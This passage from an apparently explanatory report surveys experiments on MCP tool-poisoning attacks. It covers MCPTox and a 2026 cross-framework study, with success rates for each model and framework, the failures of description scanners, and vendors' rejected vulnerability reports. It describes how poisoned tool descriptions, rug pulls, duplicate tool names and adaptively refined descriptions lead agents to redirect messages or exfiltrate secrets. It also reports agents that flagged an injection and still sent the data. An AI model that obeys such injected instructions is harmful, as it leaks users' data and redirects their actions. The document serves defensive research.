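Any review at approval can cover only what the server has shown so far. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, use the rug pull to illustrate this limit and argue that the agent's application must serve as a second line of defence while the tool is running. Fogel similarly recommends that fixed policies continue to govern reading sensitive files, using credentials, running code, sending email and changing code repositories, whatever a tool description contains.

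Such limits suit the addition tool and Deadbugz well because neither adding numbers nor formatting text requires an SSH key. If software outside the model denies the agent access to the key, the theft fails even if the model fully follows the tool description.

These defenses are harder to apply when the harmful action closely resembles what the user wanted. In the shadowing and WhatsApp demonstrations, the user had asked the agent to send a message, so a ban on sending would have kept it from doing the task. Human approval would have worked only if the dialog had clearly shown the full message and its true recipient. A program could instead compare the recipient in the tool call with the one the user had named, and stop the message if they differed.

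For cases like the finance example, Microsoft recommends human approval for access to financial data and for sharing data outside the company. But the agent's normal work involves financial data, so requiring approval for access could interrupt analysts at almost every question. Microsoft also suggests software that inspects the inputs of tool calls and blocks sensitive data. Those inputs are the right place to check, but the software has to recognise invoices that the model has summarised in its own words. A stricter rule would let the bank-details tool receive only a supplier's name and account number, in a fixed format, and reject any call with an extra field.

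## Which agents obey poisoned descriptions: two experiments

Invariant Labs demonstrated that a poisoned tool description can work, and two larger experiments have since measured how often. Both report an attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but they define success differently.

### MCPTox: the calls a model proposes

The earlier experiment, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025), built 1,348 test cases on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case paired an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers showed the model that tool's description alongside those of the server's real tools, then recorded the calls the model wrote in response. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a real tool that would carry out the malicious action. The results therefore cover only what models proposed to do,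 not any harm that followed.

The attacks' average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks, which succeeded in 46.7% of cases, left the user's task in place and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded in 26.7% or 36.7% of cases, depending on what triggered them.

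Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count these calls as successes because they are easier to notice. The description had still misled the model, so the success rate understates how often the attacks had some effect.

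Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more susceptible, because they are better at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Turning it on raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in each of the four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. The evidence on size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

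The researchers also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The smallest Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, obeyed 0.1% of them. The researchers suggest that a result gets attention because it is the latest text in the model's context, whereas a description is one of many and has to make clear when it applies. An instruction therefore has to be worded for the place where it appears, which complicates Invariant Labs' idea that models give descriptions more authority than results.

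### A test in which the tools really ran

Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace ran the second experiment in July 2026 and published it in November as *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents.

Each agent was connected to a benign MCP server, which offered five working tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious one, which offered the poisoned tools. The agent's workspace held a file with a planted secret. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. The agent was then given a harmless task.

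This design gives 9,720 combinations. Of these, 237 ended in errors and the researchers skipped 268, mostly because four frameworks do not support GPT-5.5. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 combinations, or 22.9%. Counting every error as a successful attack would raise the rate to 24.9%. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations had the same result.

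Shaikh and Montaruli sort the successes by the strength of the evidence:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a call that served the attacker | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the recording server, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the recording server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

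Verified theft was therefore rare, but 2.8% is a minimum, partly because of how the test worked. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs with the weakest evidence, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the recording server. In a real attack, the attacker would own the malicious server and already have whatever the call contained. In another 290 runs, the agent only read a planted file, which is not yet theft. For these scenarios, the real rate of theft is probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

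### Differences between models

Success rates varied by a factor of more than 100 between models. The table shows eight of the 18.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
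| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were much more resistant to poisoned descriptions than its older ones, which contradicts any general rule that more capable models are more susceptible. Mistral's models fit the rule better. Mistral Large 3 obeyed twice as often as its predecessor, Mistral Large 2, and more often than the much smaller Ministral 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age. That is plausible, but they could not observe the training.

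They also acknowledge that their scenarios come from published techniques, so similar attacks may have appeared in some models' training. There is some evidence that Anthropic's models also resist attacks outside these 45 scenarios. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which it released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

Explicit refusals have become more common in at least one model. In 530 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 refusals that cited the poisoned description. However, in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model labelled the text a prompt injection and then made the call that sent the data. A warning in the model's output therefore doesn't prove that the attack failed, but software could treat it as a signal to stop the run.

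The two experiments can give very different results for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed in 70.9% of valid cases in MCPTox and in 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment. The scenarios and the definition of success differ, and poor tool use may also have lowered the second figure. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each agent could complete its task without an attack, so a model that is bad at using tools would look safe. For the same reasons, the lower average in the later experiment does not show that agents have become safer. Neither experiment covers models released since July 2026.

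### What frameworks and applications add

Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was a baseline that used OpenAI's programming interface directly, without a framework. Its rate was 25.3%, so the other eight gave no protection on average. The researchers also read the code of all 11 frameworks and found that each passes tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

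Two frameworks did better, but not by design. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious tool copied a legitimate tool's name. Without those runs, its rate works out at 25.0%, about the same as the others.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%. The models still wrote the malicious calls, but AG2 rarely completed the outgoing request. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing it for security, because a different way of connecting its tools would let the calls through. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4%. The researchers think this format bypasses safety training that used standard tool definitions.

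Some of these results depend on the researchers' test code. When two tools share a name, the standard adapters in five frameworks, including LangChain, fail or drop one of them, but the test code kept the malicious one. Developers who use the standard adapters unchanged may therefore get some of Pydantic AI's accidental protection.

The averages also hide differences for individual models. The success rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 points across the nine similar frameworks. The finished application can also affect whether a model obeys, because it gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a poisoned description 15 times on each of several combinations of model and application. GPT-4o obeyed every time in a simple test application and never in Cursor. When the researchers copied Cursor's system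 prompt into the test application, GPT-4o's rate there fell to 6.7%.

The same prompt had little effect on other models. In Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the description in at least 93% of trials. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same system prompt, so their experiment could not have detected the effect of changing it. Their finding that the model matters most therefore applies to frameworks but may not apply to complete applications.

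Neither MCPTox nor the cross-framework experiment tested hidden changes to a tool's code. Zhao and colleagues tested a server whose tool contained hidden malicious code, and the attack succeeded in every trial, whatever the model or application. As with postmark-mcp, the model saw no sign of the attack. Fable 5's rate of 0.4% therefore doesn't show how it would fare against such a tool.

### How well scanners detect poisoned descriptions

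Software can also check a description before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios (44.4%). All 20 contained instruction-like phrases, so the other two checks caught no additional scenarios.

In some of the remaining 25 scenarios, the malicious text was in a tool's result, so the scanner could not have caught it. In others, the text was in the description but did not look like a command. One group of attacks combined non-English text with claims that the action was required for compliance, and succeeded in 66.0% of runs. A scanner that searches for English phrases is of little use against these attacks.

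It also wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. At that rate, it would raise three or four false alarms for an agent with 50 harmless tools. Six of the nine descriptions simply mentioned another tool, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file.

More elaborate scanners have also missed many attacks. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers and tested two scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught only four, although that figure is a little unfair because it mainly examines tool descriptions and only ten of the servers were built around poisoned ones. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which also examines the server's code using a language model, caught seven of ten servers with malicious tool code but only four of ten with poisoned descriptions. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

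These tests used fixed attacks, but an attacker can keep revising a description until it works. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that descriptions refined this way succeeded more often and usually escaped detection. In their tests, two commercial scanners each flagged fewer than half of the attacks of every type on all three test sets. Attackers who adapt may therefore succeed more often than the two large experiments suggest.

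### Who should check the descriptions

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations. All five were rejected:

- **MCP's software kit.** The maintainers replied that protection against rug pulls comes from "host-side review of tool calls". The host is the application that contains the agent.
- **LangChain (two reports).** Its developers said that the library should pass on exactly what the server provides and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". They closed the second report, about unchecked tool inputs, on the grounds that the software was working as intended.
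- **AutoGen.** Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted.
- **Haystack.** Its developer, deepset, expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service. It did promise to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli call this a "structural accountability vacuum", in which each layer of the software relies on another for security. They argue that in practice only the model's training protects the user, and that no model provider guarantees that protection.

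The replies show that nobody has accepted the task, but five reports are a small sample. Only LangChain and Haystack were among the frameworks in the experiment. AutoGen and AG2 share an origin but are separate projects. A company that rejects a report because its software works as designed may still add a safeguard later.

The vendors' argument is strongest for servers on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious local server can already run any code, so the software kit does not try to defend the client against it. The experiment's malicious servers also ran locally, so a real one could probably have read the planted secret without the agent's help. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that remote servers send their descriptions in the same format, and those servers need the agent's help to read a secret on the user's machine.

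Others hold the people who build and deploy the software responsible. The developer Simon Willison argued in April 2025 that the weakness is not specific to MCP, and that client makers should show users the tool descriptions and alert them to changes. The NSA's 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, similarly concludes that implementations have to provide secure defaults.

The application is the most practical place for these checks because it receives the user's request and the descriptions from every server, and can stop a call before it runs. A framework could supply the code for this without specifying which servers to trust. Pydantic AI's rule against duplicate names is a simple check that applies equally to every server and can block some attacks.
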